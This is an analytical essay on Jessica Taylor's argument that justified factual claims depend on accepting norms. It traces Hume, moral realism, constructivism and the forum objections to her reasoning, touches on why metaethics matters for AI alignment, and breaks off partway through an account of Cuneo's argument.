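# Jessica Taylor's "Is requires ought" and moral realism in AI alignment

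## Facts, norms and moral realism

Jessica Taylor published the philosophical essay "Is requires ought" on her blog, Unstable Ontology, in 2019. Taylor took two degrees in computer science at Stanford and was then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI safe. Her work there on the theory of artificial agents included a paper on "quantilizers", a design for software agents that she offered as a safer alternative to agents that maximize (MIRI, 2015). "Is requires ought" is about knowledge and has little to do with software. Taylor claims that every statement of how things are (an is-claim, such as "there is a plate on my desk") relies on at least one statement of what someone or something should do (an ought-claim, such as "check the proof before you publish it"). She also posted the essay to an online forum,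 where readers argued with her at length.

### Hume's gap

The usual worry about facts and norms runs in the other direction, from "is" to "ought". David Hume (1740) ended *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, with a remark about the moral writers he had read. They began with statements about God or human affairs, joined by "is" and "is not", and then, without notice, every sentence had an "ought" in it. Hume thought this small change mattered a great deal. Because an ought-claim expresses "some new relation or affirmation", he thought the writer should explain it and give a reason why it follows from claims of such a different sort. Philosophers call this the is–ought gap and usually shorten it to "no ought from an is".

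The inference "Stealing causes unhappiness, therefore stealing is wrong" moves from a factual premise to the conclusion that people ought not to steal. Someone could accept the premise and deny the conclusion without contradicting herself. In *Ought to Is*, Basl and Coons (2017) add the missing premise, that if stealing causes unhappiness, then stealing is wrong. This makes the argument valid, but the added premise is also an ought-claim, so the ought in the conclusion still comes from an ought in the premises, as Hume would expect.

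Hume's remark about "is" and "ought" comes at the end of a more ambitious argument. He says that morality moves people to act and that reason alone never does, so reason alone can't discover morality. In a wilful murder he finds only passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, and he locates the vice in the observer's own disapproval. This is a stronger claim than the is-ought gap, which doesn't refute moral realism by itself, though people sometimes treat it as if it did. A reader can accept that no ought-claim follows from is-claims alone and still think that some ought-claims are true, provided she thinks people come to know them in some other way.

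Taken literally, "no ought from an is" is false, as the logician A. N. Prior showed in 1960. Singer (2015) goes through his examples in *Mind the Is-Ought Gap*. From "tea-drinking is common in England" it follows logically that either tea-drinking is common in England or "all New Zealanders ought to be shot". The premise is factual and the conclusion contains an ought. Singer's answer is that the conclusion gives no moral information to anyone who accepts the premise, because the half about tea already makes it true. Hume's moralist wants a conclusion about how things ought to be in the actual world, and is-claims alone don't entail one. On this reading, the gap means that nobody can advance a moral inquiry from facts alone, which seems to be what most people had in mind.

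The meaning of a word can also include a norm. Singer repeats an example from the philosopher Gideon Rosen, in which "to flurg" means to do something that one ought not to do in front of children. It then follows from "Lauren is in front of children" that Lauren ought not to flurg, because the verb's definition already contains the norm. Singer thinks that ordinary words such as "obnoxious" work in much the same way. "Function", on which a good part of Taylor's argument rests, may be another such word, since saying that the function of the eyes is to see perhaps already means holding that they ought to see.

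Magnus and Mandle (2014), in *What kind of is-ought gap is there*, hold that one can spell out people's habits of inference in a way that forbids the step from description to norm, or equally well in a way that allows it. They conclude that the question of whether there is an is-ought gap has no categorical answer. Taylor's argument doesn't depend on this conclusion, since it is compatible with even a strict gap.

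### Three relations between is and ought

Taylor's claim is distinct from two others. The first is that an ought can be derived from an is, which Hume questioned. The second is that an is can be derived from an ought, and this derivation is logically easy. If people ought to reduce suffering, and nobody ought to do what they can't do, then people can reduce suffering, which is a statement of fact.

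Basl and Coons give a more troubling case. A student leaves an ethics course convinced that it is never wrong to maximize utility, meaning to do what is impartially best for everyone, and that it is always wrong to kill an innocent child. He concludes that killing an innocent child never maximizes utility. The inference is valid, but he sounds as if he is joking, because nobody thinks he has learned something about the world this way. Most people would tell him to reconsider a premise.

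Basl and Coons explain the mistake with a dilemma. If the student holds both premises true whatever the facts are, they imply that killing a child could never maximize utility. But he can describe circumstances in which it would, such as ones involving a bomb and a stadium full of other children, so he should drop a premise. If he holds the premises true only given how the world happens to be, then either one of them is false or he is relying on factual assumptions that already contain his conclusion. In both cases, his values give him no evidence about the facts.

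Taylor's title does not justify reasoning like this student, though a hasty reader could think it does. Taylor believes there is a plate on her desk because she sees one, and she trusts what she sees because she thinks her visual system ought to give her accurate information. Nothing about plates follows from that ought-claim, since it would be just as true if the desk were bare.

Taylor thinks that all justified is-claims depend on norms, including the private ones that a person makes about her own desk. For example, a court's finding that the defendant was in the shop on Tuesday is worth believing only if the judge weighed the evidence as judges ought to, even though the rule about weighing evidence doesn't establish where the defendant was. She makes a similar claim about meaning. To believe or doubt Fermat's last theorem, a reader first has to interpret "+" as mathematicians say it ought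 to be interpreted, because otherwise he has no theorem to be right or wrong about.

Stated side by side, the two theses don't touch. Let *p* be any is-claim and *O* any ought-claim.

- Hume: *p* does not entail *O* (leaving aside oddities like Prior's).
- Taylor: if a reflective agent is justified in believing *p*, then there is some *O* that this agent accepts.

A reflective agent is one that has a view about where its beliefs come from and whether that source is reliable. Hume's thesis concerns what follows from the content of a claim, while Taylor's concerns what a person must accept to be entitled to make it, so they can both be true. "Taylor accepts that her eyes ought to work" is an is-claim, a fact about Taylor. Someone who learned that her belief about the plate was justified could infer that fact without deriving any ought-claim. Taylor agrees. In the discussion under the essay,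 she denied that an ought becomes true because reasonable agents must accept it, and in the essay she says that her argument does not make every ought derivable from an is. She describes a web in which each is-claim depends on some ought-claim, which may in turn depend on another is-claim.

The argument does count against people who say they deal only in facts. If Taylor is right, anyone who makes justified claims has already accepted some norms, and an opponent can fairly point this out. The opponent would be arguing from the act of making a claim, which Hume's passage doesn't rule out.

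### Hypothetical and categorical, epistemic and moral

How serious a problem this is for someone who deals only in facts depends on the kind of ought. "If you want to catch the 9:40, leave now" is a hypothetical ought. It applies to you because of something you want, and stops applying when you no longer want it. "Don't torture people for fun" is supposed to be categorical, meaning that it applies to you whatever you want, even if you enjoy torture.

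Singer reports the philosopher Allan Gibbard's view that hypothetical oughts routinely follow from descriptive premises. The advice about the train amounts to little more than the fact that people who leave later miss it. Hume allows for this too. He imagines wrongly believing that a distant fruit is pleasant and then choosing a bad way of reaching it. He counts these as errors but not moral faults, and thinks the person who makes them deserves pity more than blame. So if all of Taylor's oughts have the form "if you want accurate beliefs, check your proofs", a follower of Hume can accept her whole argument without changing position.

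The distinction between epistemic and moral norms is separate from the distinction between hypothetical and categorical norms. Epistemic norms are about forming beliefs well. Moral norms are harder to define, but they are largely about how to treat others. Some epistemic norms may be categorical, since many people think you ought to believe what the evidence supports even when you don't want to. Some norms are neither epistemic nor moral, such as the chess rule that bishops move diagonally.

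In one short passage about legal systems, religions and academic disciplines, Taylor lists both a moral norm, the duty not to murder, and an epistemic one, the duty of mathematicians to check each other's proofs. Mathematics obviously needs proof-checking, but it is much less obvious that anyone's knowledge depends on the rule against murder. Without some link between moral and epistemic norms, an argument about checking proofs supports only norms about checking proofs. The philosopher Terence Cuneo has argued for moral realism by linking the two, and Taylor noticed the similarity to her own argument after she had written it.

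### Realism, naturalism and constructivism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) defines moral realism as the view that there are stance-independent moral facts, meaning facts that don't depend on any agent's beliefs or attitudes. Among realists, naturalists hold that these are natural facts, roughly the kind that people can investigate by scientific methods, while non-naturalists hold that they are a kind of their own, neither natural nor supernatural.

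Naturalists can accept Hume's gap even though they hold that moral facts are natural facts. Many of them draw a comparison to water. Water has always been H2O, but nobody could have discovered this just by thinking about the word "water". Goodness might be some natural property in the same way. Singer asks separately whether people can infer norms from facts and whether the facts fix the norms. If the facts do fix the norms, a creator who had settled every factual truth would have no moral truths left to decide. A naturalist can hold that the facts fix the norms even though people can't infer the norms from them.

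Constructivism holds that norms are valid because agents of a certain kind must accept them, so their validity depends on agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts it as a form of anti-realism, along with error theory, which holds that moral claims are meant to be true but never are, and expressivism, which holds that they express attitudes. Constructivists are easy to mistake for realists because they think some moral claims are correct.

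A naturalist, a non-naturalist and a constructivist would all call "lying is wrong" true, but for different reasons. The naturalist would say that wrongness is a natural property, perhaps a tendency to make people's lives worse, and that lying has it. The non-naturalist would say that lying is wrong in a sense that no description in natural terms captures. The constructivist would say that agents who reason and live together have to accept a rule against lying, and that without such agents it would not be true that lying is wrong.

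Taylor's 2019 claim looks most like constructivism, since it concerns what reflective agents must accept. Moral realism requires more, because the norms would have to hold whether or not any agent accepted them. She wrote in the essay that it is hard even to conceive of what "objective" would mean for these oughts, because objectivity itself depends on some of them. She was still interested in realism in July 2025, when she published the post "Towards plausible moral naturalism".

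### Why the question matters for AI

The metaethics reference page on LessWrong, where readers debated Taylor's essay, gives "How would we compute goodness?" as another way of asking what goodness is made of. Most moral philosophers would find that question odd, but it is natural for someone building a machine. If moral truths exist and a good enough reasoner finds them, much as it finds theorems, then a designer who doesn't know what is right could build a machine that reasons well and tell it to find out and act accordingly. If there are no such truths, the instruction refers to nothing, and the machine's values have to come from people, who disagree with each other and are often bad at saying what they want.

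Realism alone would not be enough for the designer's plan, because a machine could know the moral truth and be unmoved by it. Hume argued against the rationalists of his time that knowing virtue is different from conforming the will to it, so they had to show a connection between the two that held in every well-disposed mind. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, similarly argues that even if people know many mind-independent truths about what they ought to do, this knowledge does not settle what to do. In discussions of AI, this worry is called the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

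If constructivism is right, it matters for alignment which agents have to accept the norms. A reflective machine would have to accept any norm that every reflective agent must accept, and nobody would need to put those norms into it. But a powerful enough machine might not have to accept norms that hold only for creatures who live among equals and need their trust, because it might not be such a creature.

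## Why a justified belief is said to depend on norms

Taylor states her thesis as "Each 'is' claim relies implicitly or explicitly on at least one 'ought' claim", which covers every factual claim, including careless ones. In the discussion under the essay, she narrowed it to claims made by reasonable agents that can justify those claims to themselves. One critic thought this weakened the thesis dramatically.

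### Rules for thinking, and the plate on the desk

Taylor's simplest case is advice about how to think. People usually phrase such advice as commands, such as "try to have correct beliefs" or "look for contradictions among your beliefs," and a command is a kind of ought-claim. Taylor finds it hard to imagine how someone could arrive at accurate beliefs without following rules like these, at least implicitly, since there are so many ways to go wrong. So if you believe a person's claim only because you think they reason well, you are relying on the rules they reason by.

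One commenter tried to restate this in two ways. In the first, anyone who wants accurate beliefs should do whatever produces them, which the commenter considered true but a bit of a platitude. In the second, hardly anyone has accurate beliefs without following certain practices, and people are unlikely to follow practices they shouldn't, so anyone with accurate beliefs probably should follow those practices. The commenter accepted this too, but found it no more interesting than the fact that people with accurate beliefs probably have glasses.

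Taylor replied that she meant something much more like the second version, and that it was very clearly true of checking proofs. You can't justifiably believe that you have checked a proof unless you tried to read the notation correctly. This is a better answer than her general remark about going wrong. Glasses help people to see, but trying to read the notation correctly is part of checking a proof, so it is necessary and not just probably necessary.

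Taylor's other main example is her belief that there is a plate on her desk. If asked why she believes this, she can say that she sees one, but seeing a plate amounts to having the sense that a round object is there and that it is a plate, which is close to repeating the claim. She avoids this circularity by appealing to the source of that sense. She argues that her visual system functions to give her accurate information about nearby objects, that it is functioning well, and that her sense of a plate comes from it, so there is a plate.

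The word "functions" introduces the norm. Taylor admits that a claim about what her visual system is for isn't an ought-claim about her, but she thinks it is similar, and perhaps identical, to an ought-claim about the visual system.

She also needs a reason to think that the system is working. Her reason may be that her senses together show her a coherent world with few anomalies, but to check this she has to remember how coherent the world has looked, so she trusts her memory to work as it should. Even to understand the sentence about the plate, she relies on a faculty that matches words to concepts. She has to use her mind even to doubt it, and while she uses it she has to accept, at least tentatively, that its parts have a purpose.

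Taylor assumes functionalism about the mind and says she won't argue for it. Functionalism is the view that something is a pain or a belief because of the role it plays in the system it belongs to, whatever it is made of. On this view, Taylor has a mind that represents the world only if some part of her brain performs the function of representing it.

But "function" can mean either what a part in fact does, its causal role, or what the part is for, which it can fail to do. A functionalist who uses only the first meaning can describe the whole visual system without saying that it ought to do anything. Taylor needs the second meaning. Some philosophers use it too, holding that if a heart's function is to pump blood, it follows that a heart that doesn't is defective and that hearts are supposed to pump. Still, functionalism about the mind doesn't supply this meaning by itself.

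### The argument in steps

Near the end of the essay Taylor sums up her case. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. An is-claim is justified only if the system that produces it works well at getting claims of that kind right.
2. When you make the claim, you are part of that system. It works well only if you have a function in it and perform that function satisfactorily.
3. So you can regard your claim as justified only if you expect yourself to perform that function satisfactorily.
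4. A reasonable agent that expects itself to perform a function satisfactorily accepts that it ought to do so.
5. So a reasonable agent that regards its own is-claim as justified accepts at least one ought-claim.

The function in step 2 can be very small. If you tell a friend that the museum closes at six because the guard told you so, your part was to hear "six" and repeat it, but you could still have got it wrong.

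Steps 1 and 2 imply that you must in fact do your part well, but step 3 doesn't follow from them alone, because a creature could do its part perfectly without having any opinion on whether it does. Taylor gets from doing your part well to expecting that you do by limiting her claim to reflective agents. The objections about machines and animals are mostly to this limit.

Taylor calls step 4 "somewhat subtle" and explains it by analogy with tools. When she eats with a fork, she expects it to work as an eating utensil, and so applies an ought to it. When she gives an employee an order, she expects him to carry it out, and so applies an ought to him. If one of her judgments depends on her own performance, she is using herself as a tool. She is both the user who demands that the job be done properly and the tool expected to do it. To be consistent, she has to accept as the tool what she demands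 as the user. If she rejects that ought, she has to give up every judgment whose justification depends on her doing the job.

Suppose a bookkeeper adds up a long column of figures but doesn't accept that she ought to carry the tens. Since she may or may not have carried them, she has no good reason to believe her total. Taylor's point is that she can't reasonably believe it while being indifferent to whether she carries the tens.

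A commenter asked Taylor to make the point without the word "ought". Her examples can be restated without norms. She tries to eat with the fork because she expects it to work the way eating utensils do. She gives the employee orders because she wants him to follow them and expects that he will. She is confident that her visual system is reliable, and if it is, there is very probably a plate, so she is about as confident that there is a plate.

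Taylor answered that the expectation concerns a thing's function, meaning what it will do for some purpose. She said one could perhaps break this down into a more complex claim without "function", but that this is hard in practice. She also restated her main point, that people sometimes have to fulfil their function to know anything, as when they check proofs.

The commenter is right that "expect" is ambiguous, because it can express a prediction or a demand. A mother who expects her son home by ten, in the sense of demanding it, may be quite sure that he will be late. In the fork example, a prediction seems to be enough. The bookkeeper's case is harder to describe as a prediction, because she decides whether to carry the tens. It would be odd for her to predict that she will carry them, as she might predict the weather, while having no intention of doing it. So step 4 is most convincing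 for things a person does deliberately, and much less convincing for vision, which mostly works without effort.

### Theorem provers and cats

One reader offered the counterexample of a theorem prover that mechanically derives theorems from Peano arithmetic, a short list of axioms for the whole numbers. The reader thought that such a program produces is-claims that depend on no ought-claims, and that these claims stay the same if someone builds the program into a larger agent with desires.

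Taylor replied that the program isn't a reflective agent, since it can't answer a question like "what is the origin of my axioms?" In her view, anyone who describes it as having beliefs or making claims is already using a theory of what minds are supposed to do, and by that theory the program could be broken. The mathematician who relies on the program also needs oughts. The axioms ought to match the ones in a trustworthy textbook, the code ought to have no bugs and the programmer ought to test it, and the user ought to learn the notation and type in well-formed statements. If any of these fail, the mathematician has less justification for trusting the output. Another commenter added that a program that prints random but grammatical statements isn't a theorem prover, because it follows no norms of reasoning.

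This answers the objection for the mathematician. The prover falls outside the thesis because it cannot give a justification for anything.

Another critic argued that cats seem to build useful maps of the world without worrying about what they ought to do, and that they use their eyes well without thinking that eyes are for anything. One could say that a cat implicitly accepts some norm about its eyes, but one could say the same about a rock, and neither claim would help anyone predict anything.

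Taylor asked how the critic knew that cats have no norms of their own, though she agreed that cats probably aren't reflective, so her argument probably doesn't cover them. She also argued that we attribute ises and oughts together. If we interpret a cat as having a mind, the best account she knows of is that it steers around obstacles by sight because it believes its sight informs it about the world. If we don't interpret the cat as having a mind, we can't credit it with beliefs about how things are either. She added that interpreting rocks as having minds tells us nothing.

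The critic denied that "is" and "ought" are inseparable, arguing that whether a system's output matches the world can be a purely mathematical matter. Some systems' output can be interpreted so that it corresponds, part by part, to its subject, while other systems' output can't be under any interpretation. On this view, accurate maps can be rigorously distinguished from inaccurate ones without using "ought" in the definition. Taylor conceded that, given two fixed algorithms, whether one implements the other is a matter of fact. But she maintained that a mathematician needs norms to be justified in believing that a given machine implements arithmetic, and that calling the machine's output a "map" already means that it is supposed to correspond to something.

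This concession means that accuracy doesn't require norms, at least not in any way that Taylor has shown, and that her case rests on justification. A commenter defending her used a broader sense of "ought", in which a kettle ought to switch itself off when the water boils, whether or not it is aware of any norm. The thesis would then cover cats and theorem provers again, but it would be nearly worthless, because someone who learns that his beliefs involve norms only in the sense that a kettle's switch does has no reason to change his mind about anything.

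Another reader drew a related distinction between the technical content of a claim and what a speaker conveys by making it. Perhaps nearly every is-claim carries some normative implication in conversation while its content remains factual. The numbered argument is compatible with this because it doesn't require the claim's content to be normative. Taylor's remark that Fermat's last theorem means nothing without norms for reading "+" is more open to objection. It may be right, but a sentence can need a norm to have meaning without the norm being part of what it means. A chess reporter who writes "Bxe5" relies on notation conventions but reports only that a bishop captured something on e5.

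### Beliefs about where beliefs come from

A different objection concerns people, who are Taylor's best case. A reader pointed out that you can believe the plate is there without knowing anything about your visual cortex, just as people held beliefs two hundred years ago. The reader said that humans like to have an explanation of how a belief arose, but that the explanation isn't part of the belief.

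Taylor answered that the argument applies to this reader, who presumably does believe that the visual cortex produces what they see. Someone who believes that their visual cortex produces their sense of a plate, but also that it isn't giving them accurate information, should reconsider whether the plate is there.

Taylor is right that you can't keep a belief while thinking badly of its source. But it doesn't follow that you must have a good opinion of the source, or any opinion, before you are entitled to the belief, and her argument needs that stronger claim.

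She later made the same point with probabilities. Let *X* be "there is a plate on the desk" and let *R* be "my visual system reports a plate". Suppose that you think *X* as likely as not before you look, so P(*X*) = 0.5, and that you also think your visual system would report a plate whether or not there was one, so P(*R* | *X*) = 1 and P(*R* | not *X*) = 1. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a plate given the report is

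P(*X* | *R*) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.5.

The report leaves you as unsure as before. If you are certain of the plate once you get the report, so that P(*X* | *R*) = 1, your beliefs contradict each other, because no probability distribution contains all four of these numbers. You can be certain only if you think that your eyes never report a plate when the desk is bare. If you thought they did so for one bare desk in ten, P(*X* | *R*) would be 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 0.91.

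Taylor concludes from this that a coherent agent must believe its beliefs come from a source that systematically gets things right. The critic who had brought up cats replied that this holds only for an agent that has beliefs about its sources. The calculation requires a value for P(*R* | not *X*), and an agent that has never considered its own reports has none. It can still have beliefs about plates, mice and doors. The critic said most animals are like this, and most humans have mostly accurate beliefs without thinking about what produced them. If coherence is useful and reflection is difficult, evolution should mostly produce agents that are coherent without being reflective.

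Taylor more or less said that her thesis was never about such agents. In that case, how interesting the thesis is depends on how natural the category of reflective agents is. A commenter suspected that she had defined the category to make her thesis true by definition. She compared her claim to the claim that anyone who makes real mathematical statements about integers must be open to persuasion that 1 + 1 = 2. The commenter answered that "reflective" or "rational" should then be a simple notion from which the oughts follow neatly, and worried that each new ought was really another requirement added to the word's definition. The commenter offered to match a long list of such oughts with an equally long list of ways in which humans violate them.

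Academic epistemologists have a similar view that isn't limited to reflective agents. Some of them treat inquiry as a practice with a function, just as driving has the function of getting people to their destinations safely and in a reasonable time, and they derive the norms of inquiry from its function. They count even forming beliefs automatically while walking down the street as inquiry. A related theory holds that a belief has warrant only if the believer's faculties are working as they ought to when they produce it. In both cases the ought applies to the practice or the faculties, so it covers unreflective people who don't accept the norm or have never heard of it. Taylor's account also requires the believer to accept the norm. These philosophers disagree about how much force such norms have. One philosopher who derives epistemic norms from goals concludes that they bind people only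 in the way that etiquette or the rules of a game do.

### "Should" as a set point

A probability judgment such as "My eyes almost never report a plate that isn't there" is an is-claim. Even a fully reflective agent could fill in every number in the calculation and be perfectly coherent without accepting any ought-claims. Taylor therefore needs an account of what it is to accept an ought, and she gave one in the discussion.

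Taylor calls her reading of "I should" "quasi-Fristonian", after the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who describes action as the brain's way of making its own predictions come true. She doesn't accept his whole theory, but she takes from it the idea of a set point, a state that a system acts to bring about or keep. For example, a thermostat set to 20 degrees turns on the heating when the room falls below 20. On Taylor's reading, an agent believes "I should do X" if and only if it has a set point of making "I do X" true. Accepting an ought roughly means trying to make something happen, and the motivation comes from inside the agent.

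On this reading, Taylor argues that sufficiently reflective, reasonable agents that make justified is-claims have at least some set points, such as keeping their beliefs logically coherent. She also argues that if a reasonable agent has a set point for something it controls, it believes that this thing ought to happen.

The critic basically agreed about set points but objected to the word "ought", which seemed to bring in conclusions that nobody had argued for. The critic took Taylor's sentence that Fermat's last theorem could hardly be meaningful without oughts and replaced "oughts" with "Fristonian set-points". The critic found the new claim interesting and quite possibly true, but thought Taylor had come nowhere near justifying it and wanted to see a theorem.

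Taylor first listed the set points she thought a reader of Fermat's last theorem would need. The reader has to represent the sentence as the right kind of grammatical structure, apply "for all" to each individual number, and keep the interpretation in memory and recall it faithfully. The critic answered that Taylor needed to prove that a mind has to implement interpretation with set points, which isn't at all obvious. A pocket calculator, for example, treats "+" as addition because of how its circuits are laid out, and nothing inside it monitors whether it still treats "+" that way.

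She then attempted the proof. *A* is a reflective, reasonable agent, *X* is something it believes, and *Y* is whatever system produces the belief.

1. *A* believes *X*, and believes that it believes *X*.
2. *A* believes that if it believes *X*, then some system *Y* causes the belief, works well, and has *A* as an essential part.
3. *A* believes that in any such system *A* itself functions well.
4. If *A* believes that it functions well as part of *Y*, then *A* believes that it is trying to.
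5. *A* believes that if it is trying to function well as part of *Y*, it has a set point of doing so.
6. If *A* believes that it has this set point, then it has it.

So *A* has at least one set point. Taylor added that *X* could be a statement about what Fermat's last theorem means, for instance that it covers all triples of natural numbers. An agent that doesn't know this doesn't understand the theorem, so the proof would apply to meaning as well as to truth.

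The critic thought axioms 4 and 5 were the ones that could fail and asked for deeper foundations for them. Axiom 5 is close to a definition, since Taylor equates trying with having a set point. She defends axiom 4, the more important one, by arguing that good functioning is a narrow target that nobody hits by accident, and that accidental success wouldn't justify a belief anyway. But things can function well without luck or trying. Natural selection shaped the eye to work reliably, and a reflective person who knows this can trust her eyes for that reason, without thinking that she is trying to do anything. A fluent reader once tried hard to recognise letters and no longer has to. Axiom 4 therefore looks right for someone working through a difficult proof, but doubtful for someone glancing at a plate.

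Axiom 6 is also less well supported than it seems. Taylor defends it by saying that an agent is incoherent if it believes it has a set point it doesn't have, but such an agent may only be mistaken. For example, a man can sincerely believe he is trying to find out who is right in an argument when he is only trying to win.

Taylor's reading of "should" also has a problem. A smoker who has sworn off cigarettes and walks to the shop to buy some is trying to buy them, so by Taylor's definition she believes that she should, although she would deny it and may feel ashamed. Taylor could say that the smoker has two conflicting set points, or that she isn't being reasonable. But the ordinary "ought" lets people say that they are trying to do something they ought not to do, and it is hard to see how Taylor's version can allow that.

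## Whether the norms of inquiry are moral norms

The oughts so far have mostly concerned individuals, such as the bookkeeper who ought to carry the tens. But people get most of their knowledge from each other. Hardly anyone who believes Fermat's last theorem has read the proof. Most believe it because mathematicians say it is true, and Taylor argues that this is a good reason only if mathematicians follow certain norms, such as checking proofs for accuracy. Courts depend on similar norms, such as the norm that witnesses ought to be free to say what they saw.

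Taylor counts language as a social system of this kind. When people lie, others can't take their statements seriously and sometimes can't even work out what they mean. She connects this with the French theorist Jean Baudrillard, who described stages by which signs stop representing reality. On her reading, a community at the first stage has enough norms for people to understand each other's claims and for most of the claims to be true. At the second stage, people still understand the claims but can't rely on them. At the third, claims only look meaningful. A mattress advertised as "engineered for deeper living" may be an example. At the fourth, claims don't even look meaningful.

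None of this requires *you* to follow the norms. To learn from mathematicians you need them to be honest, but you could be the only one who cheats. Taylor anticipates this reply and answers with the example of a mathematics professor who is thinking of getting false theorems into journals. If he succeeds, he can't rely on the journals afterwards. That seems a small loss, since he knows which theorems he faked. Taylor also argues that if other mathematicians are like him, his decision to cheat is evidence that they cheat too, including those who taught him. So by deciding to cheat, he gains evidence that what he thinks he knows is false.

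### A hundred bureaucrats

The professor's decision can't cause anyone to have cheated in 1950, but Taylor relies on theories of rational choice for which this doesn't matter. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the action with the best expected outcome, given that it chooses that action. Under updateless decision theory, an agent should follow the rule that would have been best to adopt before it learned about its own situation, assuming that everyone who decides in the same way follows the same rule.

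Taylor offered a cleaner case in reply to a sceptical reader. One hundred bureaucrats keep a company's accounts, one after another. You are one of them, but you don't know your place in the line. You believe that your predecessors used the same decision theory as you. Each of you would somewhat like to falsify the records, but would much rather know how much money the company has. If any predecessor has falsified the records, the ones you inherit are wrong.

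Taylor gave no figures. Suppose, purely for illustration, that inheriting accurate records is worth 10 to you and corrupting them is worth 1.

- If all 100 are honest, each gets 10.
- If all 100 corrupt the records, each gets 1 and only the first in line inherits accurate records. You have a 1 in 100 chance of being first, so you can expect 1 + 10/100 = 1.1.

If all agents must decide alike, either all are honest or all corrupt the records, and honesty is clearly better. But suppose an agent treats its predecessors' conduct as settled and thinks the records are accurate with probability *q*. It then expects a payoff of 10*q* from honesty and 10*q* + 1 from corruption, so it corrupts the records whatever *q* is.

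The reader found it contrived that the bureaucrats don't know their places, and the outcome depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose they all know. Number 1 has no predecessors to learn about, so if she follows evidential decision theory she gets 11 by corrupting the records and 10 by leaving them alone. Number 2 can work this out, so she expects false records whatever she does and takes the extra 1. The same reasoning applies to everyone after her. Updateless agents choose their rule as if they didn't yet know their numbers, so they could still leave the records alone, except for number 100, whom nobody follows. But real mathematicians know roughly where they stand in the history of their subject, and it isn't obvious why they should reason as if they didn't.

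The reader also doubted that many past mathematicians had thought this way. If they hadn't, the professor can infer almost nothing about their choices from his own. Taylor replied that the argument would still apply to a group of similar mathematicians who had thought this way. She added that humans follow some decision theory even if nobody has formalised it, and that this theory may share properties with the evidential and updateless theories, since people find those intuitive.

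In the bureaucrats' case, even a little similarity between colleagues can make honesty the better choice. Suppose that only one of your 99 colleagues resembles you, that the other 98 are honest regardless, and that your corrupting the records raises by *d* the probability that he corrupts them too. He comes before you half the time, so by corrupting them you lose 10 × 0.5 × *d* = 5*d* on average and gain 1. Honesty is therefore better if *d* is above 0.2. However, Taylor set up the case so that one cheat ruins everything for everyone after him, whereas a false theorem spoils only the results that rely on it.

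It is also hard to say what it means for a person to treat his own choice as evidence. Updateless decision theory assumes that an agent knows its own source code, which people don't. And if the professor is nearly certain that he will be honest, the most likely explanation of his cheating may be a freak malfunction in his brain (the reader mentioned cosmic rays), in which case it would not be evidence about his predecessors. Taylor conceded that it is unclear how a human would apply evidential decision theory, but she thought humans could still learn from abstract agents.

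The reader guessed that mathematicians are honest because they fear exposure and value mathematical truth for its own sake. Taylor thought that valuing it for its own sake was unlikely to be inborn, and that people had probably settled on it because each expects it of the others. The reader replied that a love of truth and beauty does seem to be inborn, with culture perhaps deciding which kinds people pursue, and didn't see how any of this helped Taylor's case. Taylor then stated her position more modestly. She said that mathematicians coordinate on a way of finding things out, and that this involves accepting that they ought not to commit fraud. A good decision theory, she argued, shouldn't make anyone worse at such coordination than people who have never heard of decision theory.

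Caring about truth, whether inborn or learned, isn't the same as accepting a norm against fraud. One philosopher of science has argued that sincerely wanting the truth to spread may lead scientists to commit more fraud. A scientist who is sure of a result but can't prove it has a motive to fake the evidence.

The reader's last objection was that mathematics is among the hardest fields to corrupt, because others can check a proof fairly easily and a false theorem that gets through will eventually lead to a contradiction. So if a fear of having spoiled the field's past were what mainly kept people honest, mathematics should have more fraud than other fields, and it seems to have less. The claim that it has less needs some qualification, because SciTechDaily's *Global Study Exposes Massive Fraud in Mathematics Publishing* reports that a group led by the mathematician Ilka Agricola, working for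 the German Mathematical Society and the International Mathematical Union, uncovered years of coordinated fraud. But the methods that *Black market in science* lists are paper mills, which sell ready-made articles, predatory journals, which print nearly anything for a fee, and citation cartels, whose members cite each other. People use these to raise their publication and citation counts, and presumably few of them care whether anyone believes the theorems. They are therefore not much like Taylor's professor, and the reader's point about false theorems mostly holds.

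The argument about coordination is better than the one about evidence from one's own choices. It explains why a community of mathematicians needs a norm against fraud and teaches it to newcomers, but it doesn't give a mathematician who is sure that nobody will find out any reason to follow it.

### Rules of a game

One commenter accepted that inquiry has norms but saw no need to call them ethical. The commenter compared them to the norms of chess and suggested they could be another non-moral kind. Taylor agreed that such norms exist, but answered that at least some of the norms knowledge requires are also ethical. She said this is interesting in itself and helps justify the word "ought" against people who say her oughts have nothing to do with ethics.

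Taylor is right that some norms of inquiry are also moral norms. "Don't publish theorems you know to be false" is a rule of mathematics and also an instance of "don't deceive people". But the two rules have different grounds. Suppose the professor is about to retire, has come to hate mathematics and never wants to know another theorem. Taylor objected to the fraud because it undermines his own knowledge, and he no longer cares about that. Most people would say he still ought not to commit the fraud, because he would be deceiving his readers and wasting years of their work. Taylor's argument gives him a hypothetical reason, which lapses once he loses interest in mathematics, while the moral objection to fraud is supposed to hold regardless.

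A critic pointed out that an ought that helps people form true beliefs can also help them annihilate humanity or cause unheard-of suffering, and mentioned the Manhattan Project. Any large plan, good or bad, needs correct beliefs. Taylor replied that an ought isn't true just because reasonable agents have to accept it, and that not all true oughts follow from is-claims. So she isn't committed to saying that destroying humanity could be something people truly ought to do.

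This answers the critic, but if the oughts that inquiry requires need not be true oughts, showing that a scientist accepts them doesn't show that he has accepted anything morally correct. Taylor did say that the critic's favourite film on the subject was too optimistic about how much science people can do under a regime of pervasive deception. She may well be right, which would mean that thoroughly dishonest societies are bad at finding things out. But the physicists at Los Alamos needed to be honest only with each other. They could get the physics right while keeping the project secret from nearly everyone else, whereas under ordinary morality outsiders matter too.

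Other readers asked how the oughts affect what an agent does. One said that the oughts don't prescribe any particular course of action, and that it is easy to describe thinkers who wouldn't find universal moral truths compelling. Taylor said she meant oughts that reasoning agents find compelling, and that these limit what an agent does without determining it. For example, a mathematician who accepts all of them still has to decide whether to work on bombs.

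### Cuneo's argument

Terence Cuneo tries to get from knowledge to morality by another route in *The Normative Web* (2007). His main argument is short:

1. If there are no moral facts, there are no epistemic facts, such as the fact that a belief is justified or that someone's reasoning is irrational.
2. There are epistemic facts.
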